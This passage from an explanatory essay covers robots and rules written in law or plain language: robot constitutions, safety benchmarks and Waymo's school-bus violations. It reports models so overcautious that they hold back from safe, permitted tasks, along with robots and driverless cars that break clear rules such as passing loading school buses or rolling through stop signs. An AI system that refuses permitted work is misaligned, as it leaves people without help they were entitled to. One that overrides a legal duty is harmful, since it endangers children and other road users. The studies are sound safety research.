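One remedy is to have lawyers check the code. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for writing statutes as software and reports a small trial of this approach. After a two-hour introduction to the language, lawyers had to say whether they could certify that some code did exactly what the law said. The researchers had planted an error in it. In the second round, seven lawyers said yes, and two of those seven spotted the error. The researchers call this very encouraging for such a short course, but the other five vouched for faulty code, which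 is a concern for anyone relying on their certification. Many lawyers declined to certify the code, which was the right answer, though the researchers attribute this to their being French and unfamiliar with the American tax code.

Another remedy is to change the law. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Software enforces the regulation automatically, but the text is often unclear, so programmers end up deciding what is lawful. The paper proposes writing such laws as precisely as a mathematical text, and perhaps even making the program the official law. This would at least let drivers read the rule that applies to them. Hart's objection to precision still applies, because a legislature that publishes a program also decides cases it has not thought of. The speeding experiment also shows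 that a rule can contain an exact number and still omit much of what a program needs.

Shay and colleagues recommended that a committee set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection. They also cautioned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because details that seem minor need to be decided by someone with the authority to make rules. Prakken reached much the same conclusion about driving standards.

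In their later article, Hartzog and colleagues argue for keeping some human discretion instead of specifying every rule completely. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that whoever automates one stage should preserve or increase human judgment in another. For example, a camera might detect every speeding car while an officer decides which drivers deserve a ticket. This approach makes sense for judging a robot's behaviour after the event, and California's review of notices about driverless cars works in roughly this way. It does much less to shape the behaviour itself, because an official can be lenient about how a car crossed a junction only after it has crossed.

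### When the robot asks about an improper request

A robot can also ask the person who gave an ambiguous instruction what she meant. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams have studied a side effect that such questions have when the instruction is also improper.

Some dialogue systems work out what a request refers to before they check whether the robot should carry it out. Suppose someone tells a household robot with such a system to throw away her flatmate's letters, and there are two piles. The robot asks, "The pile on the table or the one on the shelf?" It may be designed to refuse once it has worked out which pile she means, but its question implies to her that only the choice of pile is in doubt.

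*Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports experimental evidence that a robot's clarifying questions about an objectionable request mislead people about what the robot is willing to do. The questions also made the requested action seem more permissible in that situation. These findings concern people's judgements and do not show that anyone behaved worse afterwards.

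In the case of the flatmate's letters, the instruction does not make clear which pile the speaker meant, and asking is a good way to find out. Whether the robot may throw away another person's post is a separate matter and not really open. A developer could avoid suggesting otherwise by having the software check this first, so that the robot objects without asking which pile. This is harder when the norm itself is vague, as with a flatmate's old newspapers, because the robot's question may help to settle what the household regards as acceptable.

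### Letter or custom

After the speeding experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub reports that all but one said no, and that she agreed only on condition that she could build in a secret exception for herself. Some programmers who had implemented the letter of the law had found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

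The programmers were objecting to tickets for human drivers, so their objections don't show that people want machines to follow custom rather than the letter of the law. Someone who resents a fine for doing 33 in a 30 zone might still want a driverless taxi to keep to 30 outside her children's school, because she would have to pay the fine, whereas the taxi's caution would delay her by a few seconds at most. Her preference may also change if she is stuck behind the taxi, or riding in it and late for a train.

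The meaning of such an answer depends heavily on the question's wording. A person could sensibly say yes to both "Should a driverless car obey the speed limit?" and "Should a driverless car keep up with the traffic around it?" The two answers conflict only on a road where everyone is speeding, so unless the survey mentions such a road, they don't show which rule she would put first.

In the bankruptcy study, participants' willingness to see their software used varied with the proposed use and with their own training. Escher and colleagues asked participants whether they would let a legal-advice website for the public use their team's tool. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, as did four of the six law students. They then asked about a hypothetical overloaded local court, in which clerks without legal training would record the software's output as the official outcome. Fifteen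 computer scientists were still willing, but none of the law students were. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused.

Most of the people who answered yes had just built a tool that gave wrong or incomplete advice, and they had not noticed. Their willingness is evidence of how they felt about their work, not of its quality. Similarly, if people have never shared a road with cars that follow the letter of the law or with cars that drive as others do, their preference for one kind cannot show whether they would accept its behaviour once they met it, or which kind would injure fewer people.

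## Tests of robots that are given rules in ordinary language

The students in the speeding experiment had to choose a tolerance before their programs could issue a ticket, but a developer who uses a language model to direct a robot can state the rule in ordinary words and leave its gaps unfilled. The model will still produce a decision. Researchers have measured how often these decisions match what people want, first by asking models about described situations and more recently by recording what robot arms do.

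### How a written rule reaches the motors

A developer can give a model its robot constitution by putting the text at the start of every request, followed by a camera image, a description of the robot's situation and a proposed action. The model then answers a question, such as whether the action violates the constitution.

The model converts the whole request into numbers and calculates how probable each possible continuation is, with no separate step for looking up the relevant rule and applying it. The calculation depends on billions of values that were adjusted in training, mostly to make the model good at predicting human writing. If a rule mentions "fragile" objects, the word affects the answer through what the model has learned about how people use it. Nobody wrote a definition of the word for the model, so an engineer can't look one up in a file.

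Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model with a constitution in live video calls. The model viewed a table through a person's camera and checked the instructions it received against the constitution. The team compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" to get a violation score. Cutting a banana with a knife scored 0%, and using the knife on a hand scored 92%. But on another occasion, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule about fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things.

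The objection to the banana was a mistake, since few cooks would hesitate over one. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. The rule left open whether an egg is a living thing, so the answer depended on the model's training. The model also cited a rule for its answer, so an engineer could amend that rule, although the rule may not be what produced the answer.

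A vision-language-action model produces movements instead of a written answer. OpenVLA, for example, converts an image and an instruction into seven numbers that specify how the gripper should shift, turn, and open or close. Developers train such models to copy recorded demonstrations, in which a person nearly always completes the task. A written rule is therefore likely to change the movement only if training has linked similar words to a different movement.

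Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, measured how strongly the object named in an instruction affects a robot's movement. They kept the camera image fixed and changed only the named object, for instance from a black bowl to a ramekin. They counted a movement as changed if the difference was larger than 95% of those caused by rewording alone. About 5% of rewordings would pass that test, and OpenVLA's movement changed in only 6.8% of 600 cases. The figure for Octo, another model, was 42.7%. In a related test, the team could recover the intended object from OpenVLA's internal values, so the object's name had apparently reached the model, even though it had little effect on the arm.

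This is one reason to have a language model check an instruction before a second model acts on it. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would use a constitution to make this check, but they have not built the complete system.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark

In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues released ASIMOV, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions. They used AI models to generate fictional accidents because staging thousands of real ones would be unsafe.

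The researchers began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, recorded by robots and people wearing cameras. A model proposed a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw might be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but wrong for a butler clearing the dining table. The model also wrote a rule based on the scene, in this case never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

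Other questions came from American hospital records of injuries. The team also collected a small set of pictures by hand because a model could often answer the generated questions without looking at the image. For an instruction such as "Place finger under this", the model has to look at the picture, since the instruction could be harmless or very dangerous depending on what "this" is.

People then voted on whether instructions were undesirable. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and a model's score is the percentage of its judgments that match the labels. Most of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro and some used GPT-4 Turbo. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

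The team built a constitution by merging thousands of generated rules, adding each one only if it caused no ethical conflict and nothing similar was already there. Some rules suited only certain places. For example, a rule against touching door handles "without adult supervision" might make sense in a clinic but would severely limit a household robot.

The team then used a model to search for counterexamples. The model generated a situation in which following a rule would be wrong and wrote an amendment to cover it. It repeated this until it found no more counterexamples or reached a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amendment allows an injury that minimises overall harm.

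This process finds some cases that a legislature would have missed, but it covers them with more general words. "Minimise harm" doesn't specify how to weigh a scar against a small chance of cancer. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules tended to be general and wordy, which is roughly what one would expect from Hart's argument about guidelines on interpretation.

### Short and long constitutions

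Under the best constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time. Five rounds of amendment raised another constitution's agreement rate from 68.7% to 80.6%. These figures are averages over two tests. In the ordinary test, the model judged each instruction. In the other, the researchers told it to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution, to see how much guidance came from the text and how much from the model.

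| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary test | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
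| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the ordinary test, the longest constitution beat having none by only about four points. Even that comparison was biased towards the constitution, because without one the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The short constitution that appealed to a good person did at least as well as the longest one. The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. It contains almost no information about kitchens or chainsaws, so the model must have relied almost entirely on what it had learned in training.

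Specific rules helped much more when the model's values were unreliable. A robot can check whether it is obeying "Do not exit the fenced area" without judging what is good. But the longest constitution is about as long as a short novel, so a person would struggle to review it and a robot would lose time processing it before each decision. A shorter version, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3%.

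Adding text did not always raise scores. Before amendment, the 32 rules scored lower than no constitution, and ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5% in the ordinary test. The team compared 339 constitutions, so the top score is probably partly due to luck. With so few human labels, a difference of one or two points could also be due to chance.

### Later versions of ASIMOV

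*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. The researchers tested leading models as of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average.

The models were worse at judging what to do about the danger. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to point at him and tell her. The model has to decide whether this would eliminate the risk, reduce it, increase it or make no difference. The top models scored 74% on questions about an action's effect and 66% on how severe the most likely injury would be after it. With video instead of text, GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks fell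 by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27.

Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the team discarded items on which they disagreed too much. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the cases where a rule is open to interpretation. A score of 92% therefore measures performance on what Hart would call plain cases. A model could get all of them right and still handle the open cases in a way that half its users would object to.

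The image tests measured whether models obeyed exact limits. A typical rule states that each arm can carry 10 kg, that anything between 10 and 20 kg needs both arms, and that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg. When asked to point to objects they could safely handle, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The rules had no gaps, but the models misjudged the objects or the gripper. All the models did better when they had more time to reason before answering, and extra training on worked reasoning produced a model that beat the rest.

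### From judging an action to performing it

None of these questions required a robot to move, and a model that identifies a hazard in a written description may still direct a robot arm to create it.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot's task is to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. The pairing solves a common problem in safety tests, where a clumsy robot can look careful because it fails to complete the dangerous task. If a robot puts the power bank on the tray but not on the cooktop, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

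They also recorded how far the robot got. It "attempts" a task when its gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and "commits" when the movement is nearly irreversible. A robot that swings a phone over the cooktop and drops it slightly to one side has therefore committed to the hazardous task without completing it.

The team trained four vision-language-action models on recordings of safe tasks only, then compared early and late versions on ten pairs from a collection of 51 scenarios. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The same happened when the team ran one of the models, π0, on a real robot arm with five pairs of tasks. The trial was small, but it makes it unlikely that the effect comes from the simulator.

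The instructions in the dangerous scenes were clear and omitted only an exception that any adult would assume. The training recordings never showed a robot declining to act. Training on safe tasks did not teach the system to apply the exception when controlling the arm, even if its language model had the general knowledge that a developer might have expected it to use.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a separate model checked the scene at the start of the task and about every 20 steps, and blocked the arm if it detected danger. This failed when the model did not recognise the hazard. In the second, they added recordings of refusals to the training data, one for each safe demonstration. The robot then tended to learn superficial cues, which failed when a safe scene and a dangerous one looked or sounded alike.

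An instruction can also rest on a false assumption, as when somebody asks for a mug from a table that has none. The request doesn't specify what to do in that case, and most people would stop and say there is no mug. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 1,413 such cases in simulation. Some instructions contradict themselves, some name an absent object, some give the wrong position for an object, and others ask for something physically impossible. Eight models attempted each case and a matching valid task.

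The false assumptions reduced completion of the original task by between 17.3 and 56.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The robots' movements suggest that they were still attempting the task rather than declining to act. In many of the cases where a model could do the valid task and failed the invalid one, the arm still approached the original object. Over the first 20 movements, its path had an average similarity score above 0.65 for every model. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence", in which the robot keeps pursuing the task but fails to complete it.

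The team also ran every case with an added instruction to check the assumptions first and not act if any were false. This gave the models a written rule for the gap being tested, but it did not reliably change their behaviour, and some became worse at valid tasks. The models had learned to produce movements, and nothing required them to be able to refuse. The result is evidence against relying on an extra sentence in the prompt, but it does not show that robots cannot learn to stop.

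Many unsafe movements have causes other than the wording of instructions. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous and contradictory instructions among 13 kinds of hazard, alongside excessive force, hot surfaces and blocked views. Across 66 simulated scenarios, changes to the layout or the camera image made behaviour much more dangerous than ordinary rewording did. Weaker models also tended to fail dangerously rather than cautiously.

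### Recovering or handing over to a person

Once something has gone wrong, stopping may not be enough. A robot that has knocked over a box of rice can sweep it up, but one that has cracked a bottle of drain cleaner should probably keep away and call somebody. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell such situations apart.

A model had to choose among six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed with precautions, recover, or hand over to a person. It also had to identify the risk and describe a suitable next action. After a failure, recovery is correct if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy; otherwise a person should take over. Only the test's 540 image sequences include this choice between recovering and handing over, and its other 1,092 items are single images. All the images come from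 generated video, and no robot carried out the model's decisions.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the existing models, got everything right in 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. On the choice of response alone, Claude was correct only about 72% of the time. When three further experts labelled a sample, their majority choice matched the official answer in 94.0% of the images and 91.7% of the sequences, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the shortfall. But the team designed the scenes to give each answer a clear basis. Experts would probably agree less about accidents in real homes, where "irreversible" and "workable" are open to interpretation.

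The strongest models mostly erred by being too cautious. Claude simply went ahead in under 5% of the cases where it should have refused, asked a question, taken precautions or turned to a person. But it held back in 49.2% of the single images and 42.1% of the sequences where it should simply have gone ahead. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time even when it had identified the risk and chosen the right response.

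Cui and colleagues then trained two small models on 40,000 examples. The larger one improved from 13.1% to 27.4% on the sequences. It never went ahead when it should have held back, but it held back in 71.9% of the sequences where proceeding was safe. Training also made both models hand over more often when they could have recovered. A household robot like that would rarely cause an accident, but it might not save its owner any work.

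### Deciding when to ask

A robot needs a way to tell when a gap in its instructions is serious enough to justify a question. KnowNo, the method presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), decides when to ask based on the language model's confidence in each reading of an instruction.

Suppose the owner points to a pan of soup and says, "Put that away." The model gives the fridge a score of 0.48, the freezer 0.41 and the bin 0.11. The fridge and the freezer are both above the cut-off of 0.30, so the robot asks which she wants.

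Suppose the developer sets that cut-off using 100 earlier instructions whose right readings are known, and tolerates an error rate of 15%. She lists the score the model gave each right reading and uses the 15th lowest, here 0.30, as the cut-off. If she tolerated more errors, the cut-off might rise to 0.45, and the robot would refrigerate the soup without asking.

The method gives every mistake the same weight. Freezing soup that belonged in the fridge means an hour of thawing, whereas throwing it away may leave somebody without dinner. If the scores had been 0.80 for the fridge and 0.20 for the bin, the robot would have acted without asking. It would have done the same with those scores if the choice had been between a dishwasher-safe plate and an heirloom.

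*CASEL* (2026), a later method for software agents, weighs the uncertainty of each action by the consequences of getting it wrong. Of three equally uncertain actions, one might go ahead, another might run first in an isolated copy of the system, and the third might wait for a person's approval. A robot could use the same arithmetic. A 10% chance of a £2 mistake is an expected loss of 20p, which hardly justifies interrupting someone with a question, but the same chance of a £2,000 mistake is an expected loss of £200. However, someone would have to supply those costs, and a kitchen robot has no isolated copy of the kitchen in which to test an action such as pouring away soup.

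A developer can also add a check that screens instructions before the robot's arm moves. Jin and colleagues built one that extracts the requested object and action, assesses whether the request makes sense in the scene, and then allows the movement or holds it back. Without the check, when OpenVLA was given invalid instructions, such as blank or impossible ones, it moved much as it did for the original valid command 92.7% of the time. The check reduced this to 2.8%. It also let through 94.0% of normal commands, so it would have unnecessarily paused about one in 17.

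*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, notes that existing tests of whether robots know when not to act each cover only one kind of trigger or one type of input. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) announced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, tests more parts of this decision together. It measures whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe commands to the arm, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

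Parada calls the accompanying planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety limits and detecting people nearby. This is the developer's own assessment. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work. This includes healthcare, transport and other areas where "safety protocols are vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Users must decide for themselves whether that covers a robot carrying hot soup through a family kitchen.

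## How robots in daily use apply written and unwritten rules

Researchers choose the scenes in a benchmark and know the right answers, but a robot working in a city has to handle whatever situations arise. Usually only its operator has a full record of what it did. Austin, Texas, is a partial exception, because cameras on the school district's buses film vehicles that pass them illegally. In the 2025–26 school year, those cameras repeatedly filmed Waymo's driverless taxis doing so.

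### The school-bus rule in Texas and Georgia

Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code* requires a driver approaching a school bus from either direction to stop before reaching it if the bus has stopped for students and is showing its warning signal. She must wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals her to proceed, or the warning signal is switched off. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250.

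A driver need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway, or for one in a loading zone on a controlled-access highway where pedestrians may not cross. The legislature defined "separate", apparently because it expected disputes over the word. Two roadways are separate if a barrier, a space closed to vehicles or a dividing section built to impede traffic lies between them, but a left-turn lane alone does not make them separate.

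Georgia's statute, in Justia's *Duty of driver of vehicle meeting or overtaking school bus* (2023), is similar but has no provision for a bus driver to wave traffic on. It exempts drivers on the far side of a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier. In the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Unofficial Opinion U2018-2* (2018), an assistant attorney general concluded that an amendment that year had also exempted oncoming drivers on roads divided only by a turn lane. The legislature reversed this in February 2019. Passing a bus across a painted turn lane was therefore illegal in May 2018, legal in September 2018 and illegal again in March 2019.

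A company that runs cars in both states has to store these exceptions, update them when the law changes, and know what divides each road. This is laborious but takes little judgment once somebody has read the statute.

Georgia's school-bus statute leaves a small gap because it mentions only the bus and its signals. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' driving manual, in *Sharing the Road*, tells drivers to wait until the signals are off and all the passengers have cleared the roadway. A car programmed from the statute alone could treat its duty to wait as over while a slow child was still crossing, though other rules would still forbid hitting the child. This gap does not explain the violations that the districts logged, since the cars passed while the stop arms were still out.

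### What the districts counted

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a filing by the US road-safety regulator, the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove the full length of its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. Georgia's statute uses the phrase "meeting or overtaking" a bus. Whether that covers a car on a side street is arguable, but it clearly covers a car driving along the side of the bus.

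The regulator learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator judged that similar incidents had probably happened already.

Atlanta's school district had recorded six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 violations since the start of the school year. Four days later, Topka, the head of the regulator's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The counts then rose, though the published figures do not always agree.

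| Date of the count | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 6 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | not given |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 | 9 |

The December figures come from CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and the figure of 24 comes from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The last row comes from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Blad may have used a slightly older total for Austin.

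None of the reports describes an injury, but children were visible in the video of seven of the 22 Austin cases that a local broadcaster had counted by January, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from a lawyer for the district quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

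### Why the cars drove on

On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), two of the cars' behaviours conflicted. The cars stopped for school buses, but they were also designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which Waymo took to include public buses and school buses. If a car waiting for a school bus determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, it drove on.

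In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding somebody. The software's order of priorities was already mistaken, but this had apparently done no harm until engineers changed the prediction method.

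The law in both states settles this conflict. Drivers may not move while the signals are on, though in Texas the bus driver can wave a waiting car through if it really is in the way. A competent person with the same statute and the same view of the road would not have had to guess. On Waymo's account, then, the cars broke a clear rule because an engineering error ranked a courtesy above a legal duty. Speedy, the robot in Asimov's story, stalled because its rules had lost their ranking in a similar way. Waymo's remedy was to stop the cars from putting getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus.

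Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and it believes the fault first occurred on 22 September. But Austin had logged 19 violations by 20 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the earliest to the first week of classes in August. Atlanta had been counting violations since May. Some of the early violations therefore probably had another cause.

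The rule may still have been hard to apply in some of the unexplained cases. A bus driver's wave that a person would easily understand may be ambiguous on camera. A low kerb down the middle of a road might or might not count as a section "constructed to impede" traffic. However, nothing in the public descriptions suggests that either problem arose, and most describe only a car passing a bus whose stop arm was out.

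### After the software fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first case Waymo knows of and the last car's update.

The school district's lawyer complained on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of the 5th about the updates. This is weak evidence that the fix had failed, because some cars were running the old software until the 17th. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company spent four hours testing two of its cars there. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed, which is stronger evidence that the fix had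 failed.

FOX 7 Austin lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. In the January case, a remote worker had wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, so correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented that violation. Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on bus light patterns in different conditions, which suggests that its engineers suspected a perception failure in at least some cases.

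On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier fix worked, and opening one does not mean the regulator has found that the fix failed. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

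Both statements can be true, but they show less than they seem to, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose cars illegally passed 20 buses in the 13 school weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 1.5 to 0.9. If the fleet also drove more miles each week, the rate per mile fell further. These numbers are invented because the regulator marked the real total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

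Even a falling rate would not show that the remedy was adequate, since a correction that works should leave no violations with the same cause. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the query's aim, which is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". Outsiders cannot identify these causes from video, because a car that stops and then drives on looks the same whether it missed the flashing lights, misjudged the bus driver's intentions or received bad advice. Distinguishing these causes requires Waymo's logs, and even the regulator had to ask the company for the details, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

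The absence of citations also doesn't prove that there were no violations. In Austin, a citation requires a camera to catch the car, a contractor to select the clip and a police officer to agree that the driver broke the law. Waymo found what it reported as its first case, on 22 September, in its own data. The car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the school bus, but received no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

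### How often people pass school buses

Human drivers often break this rule. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from an association of state school-transport directors of 42 million illegal passings a year in the United States, or about 233,000 a day over a 180-day school year. Police in Austin have issued more than 7,000 violations, and Waymo received 24 of them, or about one in 290.

Whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers depends on its cars' share of all encounters between vehicles and stopped school buses in Austin, which nobody has published. If that share was one in 1,000, Waymo's cars broke the rule at more than three times the average rate, but if it was one in 100, they broke it at about a third of the average rate. Waymo says its vehicles meet school buses thousands of times a week across the country, but that figure covers several cities and may include buses that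 were not loading.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, nevertheless told KSAT that the November updates had made the company's cars perform better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the company's public filing omits those rates, so nobody outside can check the comparison. Peña also cited Waymo's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, but a car with a good injury record can still disobey the school-bus rule.

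Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is partly fair, because one company controls every car and can correct them all at once. But a single driver may meet a stopped school bus only a few times a month, so most would avoid a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first. A fleet that meets buses every day would get repeat tickets even if it broke the rule in a smaller share of those encounters.

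Human drivers also passed the school bus on the morning of 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, records that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four other cars passed the bus while the Waymo car waited, and another followed it past the bus afterwards. Three of these drivers were travelling in the same direction as the bus, in the next lane, where no exception in either state's law could have covered them. They probably knew the rule, or would have recognised it if asked, so the fact that many drivers break a rule is poor evidence that it is unclear.

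Where violations are recorded also depends on which buses have cameras. Austin has them on all 519 of its buses. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents with driverless cars, which could mean that the cars followed the rules there or that nobody filmed their violations.

### Two designs for a stop sign

Drivers roll slowly through empty junctions at stop signs so often that some developers have treated the habit as a custom worth copying. In Texas, for instance, the written rule requires a driver at a stop sign to stop, then allows her to proceed when she can enter the junction safely and without interfering with other traffic. The requirement to stop leaves little to interpret, but the driver must judge how near another car has to be before entering would interfere with it.

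From October 2020, Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision, could roll through some junctions despite the clear requirement to stop at a stop sign. According to Tesla's recall notice of early 2022 (22V-037), it could do this only if every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be moving at no more than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with good visibility and no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

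The engineers had written an exception to the stop-sign rule that the law does not contain, and had defined it more carefully than most drivers who roll through stop signs would. The exception was arguably harmless when nobody was there, but it applied whenever the car detected nobody, and the car could miss someone. At 5.6 mph, a car travels 2.5 metres each second and crosses a three-metre pedestrian crossing in little more than a second. A full stop gives the cameras more time to detect a cyclist they missed on the approach. The rule is therefore most useful when the cameras have missed someone, and the car cannot identify those cases.

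*Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*, a 2015 New York Times article by Richtel and Dougherty, describes a 2009 test in which one of Google's cars could not get through a four-way stop. The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward, looking for an opening, so it stayed where it was. Part of the rule for four-way stops was open to interpretation, and the car's designers had interpreted that part very strictly, requiring the car to let anyone still moving go first.

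Guizzo's *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (IEEE Spectrum, 2011) describes Google's solution, a car that yields as the law requires but edges forward a little to show that it intends to go if the others do not give way in turn. This breaks no rule, because a car can make the full stop the law requires and then follow the custom by which drivers negotiate who goes next. Google's designers had at first ignored that custom, although the law left drivers to work out the matter themselves. Tesla's designers copied a custom on a matter the law had already settled.

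Lawful caution can also cause collisions with people who do not expect it. The same New York Times article describes a Google car that slowed for a pedestrian at a crossing in 2015. The employee on board braked, and a human-driven car hit the Google car from behind. The driver behind was presumably legally at fault. Because the employee did some of the braking, the case does not show how the software alone would have handled the crossing.

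Developers have a commercial reason to correct this sort of behaviour, because passengers dislike sitting at junctions. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working* that Waymo began changing its cars late in 2025 to drive less passively. No public evidence connects this change to the school-bus violations, although driving on to avoid blocking a bus is also less passive than waiting. Waymo's own explanation for the violations is narrower.

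### Why a cautious robot freezes in a crowd

Traffic law at least requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, but hardly any written rules govern who gives way to whom on a crowded pavement or in a station. People manage by adjusting their paths slightly as they approach one another, each relying on the other to adjust too.

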